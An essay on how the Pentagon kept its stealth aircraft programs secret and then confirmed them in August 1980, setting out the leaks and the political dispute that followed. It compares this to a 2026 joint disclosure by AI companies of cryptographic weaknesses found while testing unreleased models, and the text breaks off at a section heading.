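# The 1980 disclosure of US stealth technology and what it suggests about reporting AI capabilities developed in secret

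## The stealth programs and the secrecy around them before 1980

Stealth, which engineers call low observables, is a set of techniques for making an aircraft hard to detect, especially by radar. They include shaping the airframe, choosing the materials for its skin, and reducing its heat and noise. The United States used them to develop combat aircraft during the 1970s, and for part of that time the government kept even the existence of the work secret. On August 22, 1980, during a presidential election campaign, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown confirmed at a Pentagon press conference that the work existed.

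Brown announced a technology that day. People often remember him unveiling the B-2 bomber, but it did not exist yet. In the transcript, Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), he describes the bomber as "in the design stage" and one of several candidates. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states reveal new weapons, the Air Force asked Northrop and Lockheed for formal proposals in September 1980, announced Northrop's win in October 1981, and settled on the name B-2 in 1984. The public first saw the aircraft in November 1988. In August 1980, the United States had conducted a few years of flight tests and had a small attack aircraft on order at Lockheed, the F-117, which Brown did not mention.

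### What radar measures

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the target, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The strength of the echo depends on the target's radar cross-section, which is the area of an imaginary target that would catch the radar's energy, scatter it equally in every direction, and return the same echo as the real aircraft. It is measured in square meters but can be very different from the aircraft's physical size. A flat plate has a large cross-section when it faces the radar and a much smaller one when it is tilted, because it then reflects most of the energy away from the radar.

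A radar's maximum detection range grows only as the fourth root of σ. The transmitted energy spreads out on its way to the target, so the power arriving there falls with the square of the distance R. The echo spreads out and weakens by the same factor on the way back, so the power returning to the antenna is proportional to σ/R⁴. The maximum range is the distance at which this power falls to the weakest echo the receiver can pick out of the noise.

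Radar detection range varies with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, so designers must reduce the cross-section greatly to shorten the range much. If a radar can detect an aircraft at 100 miles, halving the cross-section reduces that range to 84 miles, and a hundredfold cut reduces it to 32. In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to reduce Soviet detection ranges by a factor of ten. This required reducing the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand, as the historian Westwick (2021) points out in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*.

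Radar-absorbing coatings alone could not reduce an aircraft's radar return enough, and by Westwick's account shape mattered more than materials. Lockheed designed an airframe of flat panels, each tilted to reflect radar energy away from its source. Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, had found a way to calculate how such panels scatter radar waves by drawing on published work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev.

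Stealth threatened Soviet air defense mainly by reducing the time it had to respond. A long-range radar has to find the intruder, operators have to pass the track to a missile battery, and the battery has to lock on and fire. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, explains in *Skunk Works* that an aircraft first detected fifteen miles from its target, rather than fifty, would arrive before the defenders could finish that sequence. (By the fourth-root rule, reducing the detection range that much requires cutting the aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of about 120.) Newspapers liked to call such aircraft "invisible", but the word was imprecise. Brown conceded in 1980 that the Soviets would know an aircraft was coming, but too late to intercept it.

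The Soviets had invested heavily in air defense. The Christian Science Monitor's August 1980 article *'Stealth' plane* counted 10,000 Soviet surface-to-air missiles and 2,600 interceptor aircraft. Brown put Soviet spending on air defense at probably over $100 billion. Soviet-made defenses had already inflicted heavy losses on American aircraft over Vietnam and on Israeli aircraft in 1973. William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief and an architect of the stealth program, told the same press conference that existing ways of countering these defenses were becoming less effective. Newer Soviet radars resisted jamming, and "look-down" radars could track low-flying aircraft against ground clutter. Brown added that if the Soviets copied stealth, American air defenses would suffer too, but the United States had spent far less on them.

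### From studies to aircraft

Perry traced stealth technology to reconnaissance aircraft of the early 1960s, and engineers had since applied it to cruise missiles. Brown said the air-launched cruise missile had a radar cross-section about one-hundredth that of the B-1, the conventional bomber that President Carter cancelled in 1977. Nobody had yet built a piloted combat aircraft designed primarily to be hard to detect.

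Ken Perko, who joined DARPA from an Air Force laboratory complex in 1974, asked five companies how far they thought they could reduce an aircraft's radar signature. *The Advent of Stealth*, a chronology from the program veterans of Pioneers of Stealth, records that only Northrop and McDonnell Douglas submitted sound proposals. Lockheed heard about the studies and joined them by accepting a one-dollar contract. It met Perko's targets in the spring of 1975, and Northrop met them two months later. In November 1975 the two firms received contracts worth about $1.5 million each to build full-scale models for radar testing.

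The test took place in March 1976, on a pole in the New Mexico desert. Overholser recalls in Rich's memoir that the pole at first gave a stronger radar echo than the Lockheed model on it, so the two companies had to pay for a better pole. Lockheed's model turned out to be ten times less visible than Northrop's. In April, Lockheed won the job of building two piloted demonstrators, code-named Have Blue.

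Lockheed's sales pitch slightly overstated its data. Rich rolled ball bearings across generals' desks at the Pentagon and told them that this was their airplane, meaning that it would look that small on radar. Overholser later admitted that the ball bearing comparison came from a flawed reading and that the model's echo was closer to a golf ball's. Doubts about Lockheed's figures reached the Air Force, and in late summer 1976 Lindsay Anderson, a radar expert from MIT, came to check them. Anderson had the staff glue metal balls to the model's nose, the smallest an eighth of an inch across. If the model had returned more energy than the balls, its echo would have hidden theirs. All of the balls showed up, at the strength theory predicted.

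Have Blue first flew on December 1, 1977, although Mahnken has it flying against radars from April of that year. Ponder, an Air Force public affairs writer, gives the December date in *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters* and places test pilot Bill Park in the cockpit at Groom Lake, Nevada, just after sunup. DARPA's *Tacit Blue*, a page of agency history, also has the aircraft flying by the end of 1977, and according to the veterans' chronology, flight testing had not begun in October. Mahnken's date may come from confusion with the opening of the Air Force's stealth office at the Pentagon in April 1977.

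That office, which consisted of five officers in room 5D156, immediately began a six-month study of a production aircraft without waiting for the demonstrator. In October 1977 it started an $11.1 million study of two versions, one about the size of an F-15 fighter and the other weighing 90,000 pounds. In November 1978 it gave Lockheed the contract to develop and build the F-117. Meanwhile Northrop, which had lost to Lockheed in 1976, was working for DARPA on Tacit Blue, an experimental surveillance aircraft.

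The stealth bomber came last; according to Mahnken, the Air Force decided in the spring of 1977 to buy a few stealth fighters first. There was some reason to think a bomber would work, since Rich says the radar echo from a flat-paneled shape does not depend on its size. But the question was still open in August 1980. Congress wanted the Pentagon to compare a modified B-1, a modified FB-111 (a smaller bomber already in service) and an advanced-technology design by March 1981, and Perry declined to say which would be chosen.

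### Secret details and secret existence

Normally, a person may read a document the government has marked Secret or Top Secret if they have the matching clearance and need it for their work. A compartmented program, which the Pentagon calls a special access program, also restricts access to a list of named people, so a Top Secret clearance is not enough for someone who isn't on the list.

By Rich's account, Lockheed had to argue for each worker's clearance individually, and the Air Force could refuse without giving a reason. A full background investigation took about nine months. No one could stay alone in a room with a blueprint, so if one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock the blueprint up. The flight-test crew had mugs made that showed the aircraft's nose sticking out of a cloud, and security officers classified them. Kelly Johnson, Rich's predecessor, had warned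 that the restrictions would raise costs by a quarter and urged Rich to get the project reclassified or drop it.

Those rules can protect a publicly known program. Keeping a program's existence secret is a further step, and current Pentagon categories distinguish the two. The Federation of American Scientists describes "acknowledged" special access programs, whose existence officials may admit, and "unacknowledged" ones, whose existence is classified. The Pentagon reports both kinds to Congress, but only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees may be told about a third, smaller group, the "waived" programs. Programs whose existence is classified are informally called "black."

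Whether a program's existence is secret, or only its details, matters most to people outside it. Only a senator who knows that the Air Force has a stealth program can ask what it costs and whether it works, even if the answers come in a closed session. Officials can refuse to discuss the details of a known program without misleading anyone, but when a program's existence is secret, they sooner or later have to dodge questions about it or deny that it exists.

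The accounts give three dates for when stealth became a black program. According to Rich, Have Blue became "Top Secret—Special Access Required" after Anderson's visit in 1976. A congressional inquiry, the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), found that the Pentagon compartmented the stealth program in 1977. In the veterans' chronology, Perry called for a black program at about that time, then asked for a compartmented one in 1978. These dates probably mark separate restrictions, first on the demonstrator, then on the whole effort, and then on the fighter in development. Perry told reporters that after a technical review in the summer of 1977, the Pentagon raised its investment in the technology tenfold and gave the program extraordinary protection, "even to the point of classifying the very existence of the program". The veterans say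 the aim was to protect the technology for three to five years.

The House committee thought that hardly any members of Congress, and only a handful of staff, knew about the stealth programs. Rich says the Air Force paid its $20 million share of Have Blue from a discretionary fund for secret projects that bypassed the normal appropriations process, and Lockheed's board put up the other $10 million. Congress later tightened the rules with a defense act for fiscal 1988–89, which required the Pentagon to report all its existing special access programs and give notice of new ones (Congressional Research Service, 1989).

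The program grew too large for only a handful of people to know about it. Perry estimated that by 1980 annual funding was perhaps a hundred times its initial level. In late spring he expanded the group on Capitol Hill who knew about the program to more than a hundred members and officials, according to a trade report from that autumn, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980).

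### A secret that began in the open

Work on stealth began openly and was classified later, as Mahnken notes. In June 1975 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that DARPA was paying Northrop, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas to design a combat aircraft that could escape radar. In July 1976, as The Christian Science Monitor later pointed out, *Aerospace Daily* reported that Lockheed was building a 12,000-pound, one-man "Stealth aircraft" in Burbank. Rich's memoir supports most of that report. The aircraft, Have Blue, did weigh 12,000 pounds and carry one pilot, but the newsletter's price of $90 million was three times too high.

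Coverage thinned after 1977, partly because of official requests. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article on stealth from unclassified sources but withheld it when the Pentagon asked. In March 1979, however, newspapers reported on an "invisible bomber", drawing on a government arms control document. Brown replied, "Then why are you all here?" when a reporter at the 1980 press conference cited these stories and suggested that the secret had been out for a year.

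Anyone who read the trade press, in Moscow or elsewhere, could have known by 1976 that Lockheed was building a stealth aircraft. Readers had no official confirmation, though, and didn't know how well it worked or that the Pentagon had made it a top priority. The existence of stealth was officially secret for about three years, from the summer of 1977 to August 1980. A figure of ten years fits only the F-117, which was contracted in November 1978 and publicly unveiled in November 1988.

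Stealth was a government secret, but companies as well as governments can develop AI capabilities in secret. A government agency or its contractor can develop one under classification, as the Pentagon did with stealth. Criminal law then protects the secrecy, and at least some legislators are entitled to a briefing. A company can develop one under commercial confidentiality, with trade-secret law and employment contracts keeping the staff quiet. Its most capable model may then be finished, or already in use internally, without outsiders knowing about it, and the government may know no more than the public does. Perry and Brown decided whom to brief about stealth in 1977, while in a company executives decide unless the law imposes some duty to disclose. Both cases raise the question of who should learn of a dangerous capability, when, and in how much detail.

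## How the secret became public between 1980 and 1988

By the spring of 1980 Perry and Brown could no longer keep stealth within the small group they had picked in 1977, because the program now needed large sums that only Congress could approve. Congress was then arguing about bombers. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 after about eleven years of work, and his administration proposed to put cruise missiles on existing B-52s instead, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). Many members of Congress still wanted a new bomber, and the defense authorization bill they were finishing that summer set a 1987 deadline for it. Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate for president, was using the B-1's cancellation as an example of Carter's weakness on defense.

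Perry's late-spring briefings brought the number of people on Capitol Hill who knew about stealth to more than a hundred and made the program part of that argument. The Air Force was nervous about the briefings. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that many people in Congress suspected Perry of exaggerating how soon stealth would be ready in order to head off a conventional bomber.

### The leaks of June and August

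The first leak came on June 28, when The Washington Post described a secret new bomber as "invisible to enemy radar". Perry later told the investigations subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that he and Admiral Daniel Murphy, who set the Pentagon's security policy, decided not to ask for an investigation and hoped that nobody would follow the story up. He said he then warned Brown that still more people would need briefings, and that the program's existence would not stay secret much longer. They kept its existence classified for the moment, but Brown asked Perry to start drafting new security rules in case of further leaks. If Perry's account is right, the Pentagon was preparing for a possible announcement weeks before the August leaks that Brown gave as the reason for making one.

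The next item appeared on August 11 in a Washington news column in *Aviation Week*. Schemmer quotes from it in *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years*. The magazine listed a stealth bomber among the options the White House was studying, and said several senators thought Perry had "oversold" stealth to stop an amendment for a more conventional aircraft. So the magazine's source was probably unsympathetic to the administration.

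The Washington Post's front-page story of August 14 reported that Carter would commit to a new strategic bomber to "steal a march" on the Republicans, and that Air Force enthusiasts called this bomber "Stealth" because radar could hardly detect it. A Carter campaign official told the paper that people would hear about "bomber breakthroughs" sooner or later in the campaign. The story also mentioned a Defense Science Board study that had reportedly discouraged hopes of building such an aircraft soon. Neither publication explained in detail how stealth worked or mentioned the smaller stealth aircraft that had been flying for more than two years.

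ABC's reporting is harder to date. Brown testified that the television report came between August 11 and 14, and the subcommittee also found that ABC ran an item that week. But the subcommittee's account begins with an ABC broadcast on the evening of August 20. ABC probably ran two items, the second much longer than the first.

Perry considered the August 14 story the "major security break". That same day he sent Brown the new rules, which declassified the program's existence and redefined which details would stay secret, and recommended adopting them at once. General Richard Ellis, commander of the Strategic Air Command, which would have operated any stealth bomber, wanted the Pentagon to discredit the story instead. Brown accepted Perry's advice in principle and set a final review for August 16.

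### The briefing of Benjamin Schemmer

On August 18, four days before the press conference, Perry contacted Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal*, who had withheld an article on stealth in 1978 at the Pentagon's request. Perry said that because of that favor, Brown was ready to give Schemmer an update, this time for publication. Schemmer testified that Perry seemed anxious to have the story printed and distributed by August 21. Schemmer told Perry that releasing the information was irresponsible, but he published it. The Des Moines Register's *'Leaking' for Political Gain* (1980) reported that Pentagon officials had also promised an exclusive, with no briefing for other reporters until the article was out.

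Perry, the official in charge of the program, gave Schemmer information with the approval of Secretary of Defense Brown. People called this a leak at the time, but it differed from the items of August 11 and 14, whose sources nobody has identified. Brown maintained that he could declassify the program because he had classified it. The subcommittee never received a document recording when he declassified it, so it isn't clear whether the program's existence was still formally secret when Perry talked to Schemmer.

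Schemmer's article contained far more than the leaks had. Schemmer reported that test flights had begun by early 1978, that there were four or five types of aircraft, with and without pilots, and that the Pentagon had approved some of them for production. Spending on the technology had risen from about ten million dollars a year in early 1977 to hundreds of millions. One senior official expected 300 to 400 stealth aircraft by 1990, roughly a tenth of American military aircraft. The official refused to discuss techniques, but Schemmer listed some likely ones. Schemmer also explained that a stealth attack aircraft would have to carry its bombs inside, because bombs return a strong radar echo for their size.

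Perry's testimony suggests one reason for giving all this to a journalist who was not asking for it. Perry was worried about the technical details Schemmer had collected in 1978, and the update covered only some of what was in that unpublished article. A controlled story may have looked safer than the old one, which Schemmer might have felt free to print once competitors were writing about stealth. This explanation is weakened by the fact that Schemmer had kept quiet for two years when asked and was now arguing for more silence. Schemmer told the subcommittee on August 27 that the briefing was "a directed leak for political purposes", as the Post reported in *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980).

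Some of this indignation may have come late. An unsigned note attached to a copy of Schemmer's article in the CIA's files says the editor was at first pleased that the other leaks had not mentioned the fighters. Even so, Perry's eagerness to see the article in print is hard to reconcile with a policy of saying as little as possible.

The timing also embarrassed the Pentagon in Congress. In a briefing on August 20, Perry told the full House Armed Services Committee that absolute secrecy was essential, when Schemmer's article was already at the printer. That evening ABC spent several minutes on stealth, with charts and drawings, and one member complained that television viewers had received a clearer explanation than the committee. CBS also picked up Schemmer's story before Brown said anything in public.

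### What the press conference confirmed

On August 22, Brown officially confirmed that the program existed. He said that the technology worked, that it suited aircraft with or without pilots, and that the Pentagon was using it to develop a number of them. According to the transcript in Air Force Magazine, Brown expected stealth to defeat both existing Soviet air defenses and those the Soviets were likely to deploy during the 1980s. Perry confirmed flight tests of "a number of different vehicles" and said that stealth combined many techniques. In theory it could protect any military vehicle exposed to radar-directed fire, though Brown added that it would help some much less than others.

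Lieutenant General Kelly Burke, the Air Force's head of research and development, was more restrained. He said it was too early to tell whether a stealth bomber could meet the 1987 deadline. He also pointed out that designers can put only one goal first, and that each desirable feature they include means giving up others.

The new security line ran around five kinds of information. In the written version, Perry (1980), in *Statement by William J. Perry*, lists them as:

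- the specific techniques used to reduce detectability
- the degree of success of each technique
- the characteristics of specific vehicles under development
- the funds going to specific programs
- the schedules of specific programs

Speaking to reporters, Perry added operational dates to the last of these. The stated test for secrecy was whether information could help the Soviets develop countermeasures. Brown applied it a few minutes later when he refused to name any contractors, because a name would help people trying to learn more decide where to concentrate. But the boundary was a little unclear from the start. Schemmer had just published the stealth program's approximate total funding and a forecast of how many aircraft would exist by 1990. Neither figure was for a *specific* program, so Perry had arguably kept to the rules, though barely.

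A reporter asked about a published claim that three test aircraft had crashed because of their unorthodox shape. Perry replied that the report was incorrect. When the reporter asked whether any had crashed, Brown declined to discuss the test program. Within days, Pentagon spokesmen indicated to Newsweek that at least one had crashed. Perry's answer may have been literally true, if the report had the number or the cause wrong, but anyone who took it to mean no aircraft had crashed would have been mistaken.

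The announcement did not stop the rumors. In September, the news agency NZPA's *U.S. tests first 'invisible' plane* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Lockheed had built a delta-shaped prototype bomber to a Boeing design and had been flying it in Nevada for two years. The flights in Nevada were real, but no one had yet built a stealth bomber.

### The dispute over motive

A reporter at the press conference asked Brown whether the administration was releasing the news to answer Reagan. Brown denied it and said that the Pentagon would have preferred to keep the secret as long as it could. Critics were making two charges, and the evidence for each is very different. The first was that Brown timed the announcement to help Carter's campaign. The second, more serious charge was that the administration had planted the earlier leaks to give itself an excuse for the announcement.

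Reagan accused the administration of striking a "grievous blow" to national security for political advantage. Senator John Tower, a Republican, called the announcement "reckless grandstanding" and said it did not coincide with any new breakthrough. William Van Cleave, Reagan's senior defense adviser, reminded The Christian Science Monitor that the work had begun under President Ford, who had not revealed it. Some Democrats were also unhappy. Senator John Glenn, who had sponsored the amendment calling for a bomber by 1987, thought Brown was using stealth to avoid building one.

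Brown and Perry answered the charge on September 4. Burt (1980), in *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*, reports that Brown had "absolutely no evidence" that the early disclosures came from the Pentagon, and that he described the announcement as a way to limit the damage they had done. Samuel Stratton, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called it "a strange strategy" to protect information by releasing some of it. The hearing also revealed that *Jane's All the World's Aircraft*, a standard reference book, had described a single-seat Lockheed aircraft with low radar, infrared and optical signatures in an edition published a year earlier, which had not prompted a Pentagon press conference.

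Carter defended his administration on September 9, 1980, the day the full House committee considered H. Res. 777, a resolution asking him for information about the disclosure (House of Representatives, *Full committee consideration of H. Res. 777*, 1980). In *Perth Amboy, New Jersey Informal Exchange With Reporters* (Carter, 1980), he reasonably argued that the White House had little reason to plant the *Aviation Week* item, since it criticized the administration. He also noted that thousands of workers and several dozen members of Congress knew something of the project by then.

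Carter also wrongly claimed that *Aviation Week* was the first to reveal the program. The Post had written about the bomber in June, and trade publications had covered stealth aircraft years before that. He was also wrong that the administration had disclosed only the program's existence. It had confirmed flight tests at the press conference, and Schemmer's article revealed even more.

The critics had the stronger case on the first charge. Brown may have had other reasons besides the campaign, because more people were learning the secret and Perry had expected more leaks since the start of the summer. But damage control does not explain why Perry rushed an exclusive containing new facts into print. In his opening statement on August 22, Brown said he was also speaking to correct leaked information that "misrepresented the Administration's position on a new bomber program", which was a campaign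 issue. By September, according to the subcommittee, Brown and Perry were saying that limiting the damage had been their sole motive. The Pentagon also did not request an investigation of the leaks until August 26, the day before the first hearing. The Des Moines Register contrasted this with the administration's response to a recent leak about arms sales to Morocco, when it had called in the FBI and made senior officials sign affidavits.

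The second charge depended mostly on one witness. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a retired Chief of Naval Operations who was supporting Reagan, testified under oath on September 16 that sources in the Pentagon and the White House had told him that the president had decided to leak some information about stealth. According to these sources, the leak would justify a fuller official disclosure, which would improve the Defense Department's image. Zumwalt said that two White House officials had identified David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, as the person behind the Post's August 14 story.

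Zumwalt testified under oath, but he was quoting people who were not under oath and whom he did not name. The White House dismissed his account the next day in *Charges Against the President and Administration Officials by Admiral Elmo R. Zumwalt* (1980), citing a denial by George Wilson, the Post reporter who had allegedly received the leak. Wilson's denial supports Aaron's case because he was better placed than anyone to know the source. It doesn't settle the matter, because a reporter who had promised a source anonymity would also have had a reason to deny it.

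Aaron gave the subcommittee an affidavit denying that he was the source of anything in the story. Carter wrote in a letter, quoted in The Press' *F.B.I. probe of leak* (1980), that no member of the White House staff "acting under my direction or authorisation" had leaked classified information. Read literally, this doesn't rule out a leak by an aide acting without permission, but the subcommittee took Carter to be denying that anyone on the staff had leaked. Carter also ordered the Justice Department and the FBI to find the source.

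The subcommittee wanted to question Aaron in person but never did. Carter ordered him not to attend the October 1 hearing, according to The Washington Post's *White House Aide Declines to Testify on Stealth Leaks* (1980). Stratton objected that executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain advice confidential, could not cover a conversation meant to give information to the press, and said the subcommittee would probably issue a subpoena. Two days after the hearing, Congress went home for the election. In the Senate, Richard Lugar said the intelligence committee would hold closed hearings, but Stars and Stripes (1980) quoted a committee spokesman saying it had not decided. John Stennis, another senior senator, refused to hold any.

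The subcommittee reported on February 3, 1981, after Carter had left office. It concluded that the press conference had served to make the administration look good in an election year. It did not have enough evidence to decide whether Zumwalt's story was true. The Democratic chairman supported the report, which passed without objection, so criticism of the press conference was not limited to Republicans.

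The members also said that later evidence tended to support Zumwalt, but the evidence they cited did not. It was an item in the *Armed Forces Journal* reporting that the Justice Department was still trying to determine whether the leak had been authorized, which doesn't make either answer more likely. (The online copy of the report says this was "23 months" into the inquiry, which is impossible for an inquiry that began in the second half of 1980. It is probably a scanning error for 2½ months.) The record doesn't establish whether Carter or Aaron ordered the August leaks.

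### From the bomber contract to the first flight

Reagan won the election and pursued both bombers. On October 2, 1981, he reversed Carter's policy and chose a modified B-1, the B-1B (Congressional Research Service, 1981). Northrop was selected to build the stealth bomber later that month. Over the next eight years, the Pentagon gradually released information about funding, vehicle characteristics and schedules, three of Perry's five protected categories. It kept much tighter control of the other two, the techniques and how well they worked.

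The bomber's general shape became known long before the Air Force published it. *Stealth Technology*, a New York Times article from May 1983, quoted an Air Force source who compared the design to the "flying wing", an aircraft without a separate fuselage or tail that the Air Force had tested about thirty years earlier. The cost stayed classified longer. In 1985 members of Congress were considering an amendment that would have required the Pentagon to publish it before production could begin. General Lawrence Skantze objected, arguing in Air Force Magazine's *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* that keeping even the dollar values secret was good for national security.

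The Pentagon issued a fact sheet on the stealth bomber's cost in June 1986, after a dispute with Congress, but the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Lifts Some Secrecy Shrouding Stealth Bomber* dates the first official figures to January 1988. The plan then was for 132 aircraft at about $277 million each. By May 1988 the estimate had risen to $450 million each. The Air Force told a few members of Congress, and the public then learned the figure from the press, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber* reported.

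On April 20, 1988, the Air Force released its first picture of the B-2, a rough artist's drawing that confirmed the aircraft was a flying wing, and announced that it would fly that autumn. Northrop had been pressing for more openness, complaining that it could not attract investors' favorable attention while its largest project was so secret. In August the Air Force announced a public unveiling and released more details, including a wingspan almost as wide as a B-52's (Moore, 1988, *Air Force to Unveil Stealth Bomber*).

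The F-117 became public first, when the Pentagon officially revealed it on November 10, 1988. *Two Decades of Stealth*, a 2001 article in Air Force Magazine, counts from that date when it states that rivals had had thirteen years to study the aircraft. Few people could get near one even after the announcement. According to the magazine's *The Black Jet*, the families of the unit's pilots and mechanics had to wait for a later display to see it up close.

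The Air Force unveiled the B-2 on November 22, 1988, at Northrop's plant in Palmdale, California. Wilson, in *Air Force Unveils the B2, Its Radar-Evading Stealth Bomber*, describes a dark gray aircraft shaped like a stingray emerging from its hangar, with a guard dog under each wingtip, while hundreds of Northrop workers cheered. Zumwalt's sources had named the same George Wilson as the recipient of Aaron's leak in 1980. The autumn flight the Air Force had promised did not happen. The bomber first moved under its own power in a taxi test on July 10, 1989, and Air Force Magazine's *The B-2 and Television* says NBC reported its first flight a week later.

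## The case for admitting a capability exists while protecting how it works

Brown and Perry defended the press conference before Stratton's subcommittee, and the House Armed Services Committee printed the core of their testimony in its 1981 report. Brown said that after The Washington Post's story of August 14, the Pentagon could either say nothing, try to discredit the story, or confirm that stealth existed and refuse to discuss how it worked.

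Brown thought silence would fail because people take "no comment" as confirmation when a reputable reporter publishes a spectacular story in a major newspaper. By declining to comment, the Pentagon would have confirmed the program without telling anyone which facts were still off limits, and reporters would have competed for the technical details.

He rejected General Ellis's advice to discredit the story because he thought doing so would be wrong and wouldn't work. Watergate had shown that deceiving the public damages trust in government. A denial was also unlikely to fool the Soviets, whose embassy read *Aviation Week* and the Post closely and treated both as authoritative.

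The remaining option was to acknowledge the program. Brown called this a "firebreak", after the strip of land cleared to stop a fire from spreading. The Pentagon would confirm that the program existed, which was no longer secret, and protect only the technical details.

Perry testified that he had believed since early summer that a controlled announcement would be better than a series of leaks, which might reveal sensitive details along with the program's existence. He considered disclosure inevitable, and the August 14 story only brought it forward by a few months. Hans Mark, the Secretary of the Air Force, agreed with him that "no comment" would stimulate inquiries rather than stop them. Both men also thought that nothing published so far had reduced the value of stealth, because no one had yet printed the kind of technical detail that would help the Soviets counter it. On August 22 the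 Pentagon could still confirm the program while keeping everything important secret, which might not have been possible a month later.

This is a good argument if the program's existence could no longer be kept secret, a rival needs the details to build countermeasures, and an official line between existence and details restrains insiders and reporters.

### Was the secret already lost?

Earlier leaks did little to support Brown's prediction about silence. The Pentagon had ignored the Post's June 28 story, and no other major leak followed for six weeks. Neither the *Jane's* entry nor the newspaper stories of 1979 had set off a cascade of leaks.

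In August, though, three news organizations covered stealth within a week, more than a hundred people on Capitol Hill knew about it, and bombers were a campaign issue. Brown was probably right that this story would not fade, but Perry's briefing of Schemmer makes it hard to tell how much the press would have reported without it.

The subcommittee answered that an official announcement helped the Soviets decide where to spend their money far more than unconfirmed reports did. Its members thought a stealth bomber was at least a decade away, so the Soviets would have a long time to copy the technology or prepare against it.

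Brown and the subcommittee were in effect making different guesses about how far the leaks had already convinced the Soviets that stealth worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet planner will pay for new radars only if stealth seems more likely than not to work. If the leaks had raised the planner's estimate from 10 percent to 30, which was the subcommittee's guess, a confirmation that raised it to 90 would do real damage by getting the radars funded. If the leaks had already raised it to 70, which was Brown's guess, the confirmation would change very little.

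The press conference also revealed much more than the existence of stealth technology. In the Air Force Magazine transcript, Brown says that stealth involved no new fundamental law of science. Perry volunteered that getting the full benefit required designing an aircraft from the ground up, and that such aircraft would probably cost about as much per pound as conventional ones. These statements would help a Soviet designer decide whether to start a program and whether to modify old aircraft or design new ones, though they don't explain how to shape a wing.

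Even the claim that stealth worked revealed something about how well it worked. Brown said that existing air defenses could not successfully intercept these aircraft. Soviet engineers knew the range of their own radars and how much warning their missile crews needed. If they judged that the defenses would fail once detection range fell to a third, they could use the fourth-root rule to infer that the radar cross-section had fallen by a factor of at least 81. Perry had ruled out disclosing how well each technique worked, but anyone who announces the overall effect of a capability also gives a rough lower bound on its strength.

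### Would the details stay protected?

Perry was mostly right that countermeasures depend on detail. To detect an aircraft that reflects radar waves away from their source, a radar designer wants to know at which angles and frequencies it still returns an echo, and a press conference doesn't supply that. Still, Brown told reporters that the leaks alone would make the Soviets "go to work hard on countermeasures." By his account, knowing that stealth existed was enough to start that work, and withholding the details could only make it slower and less well aimed.

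The evidence on whether the line restrained people is harder to interpret. The subcommittee found that the press conference had drawn attention to stealth instead of reducing it, and could not see how "no comment" would have done more harm. This is a fair answer to Brown's warning about competitive reporting, but a weaker one to the argument for the firebreak, which was meant to protect the details however much coverage there was.

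By that standard the results were mixed. Pentagon spokesmen hinted at a crash within days, and costs, schedules and the bomber's general shape came out by 1988, but the techniques stayed much better protected. That is roughly what Brown promised. But the old compartmented program had kept the most sensitive techniques out of the press between 1977 and 1980 without publicly stating what would stay secret, so the announcement may not be why they stayed protected.

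Acknowledgement had one clear advantage over the "no comment" the subcommittee preferred, because it spared officials the dodging and denials that a secret program eventually requires.

The subcommittee also objected that Brown had declassified the program on his own authority while belonging to an administration that stood to gain from the news. It recommended that no single official, even the Secretary of Defense, be able to release the most vital secrets without prior review by a panel including intelligence officials, the Pentagon's top security official and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Brown's reasoning could be sound and still need this check, because anyone with a success to announce will find it convenient to believe that the secret is already out.

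### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

The closest AI case to Brown's announcement came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on their websites (Anthropic, 2026). It concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets a browser check that a bank's website is genuine. Much of it depends on problems that people believe are too hard to solve, such as factoring very large numbers (the basis of RSA) or a related problem on elliptic curves. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could solve both. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics, and governments have been urging people to switch.

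The companies said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

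The government had spoken first. On December 2 the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named neither the companies nor the systems, and told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. That night eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) without mentioning any discovery.

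Britain confirmed the finding the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had found the weakness to the NSA.

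### How 2026 differed from 1980

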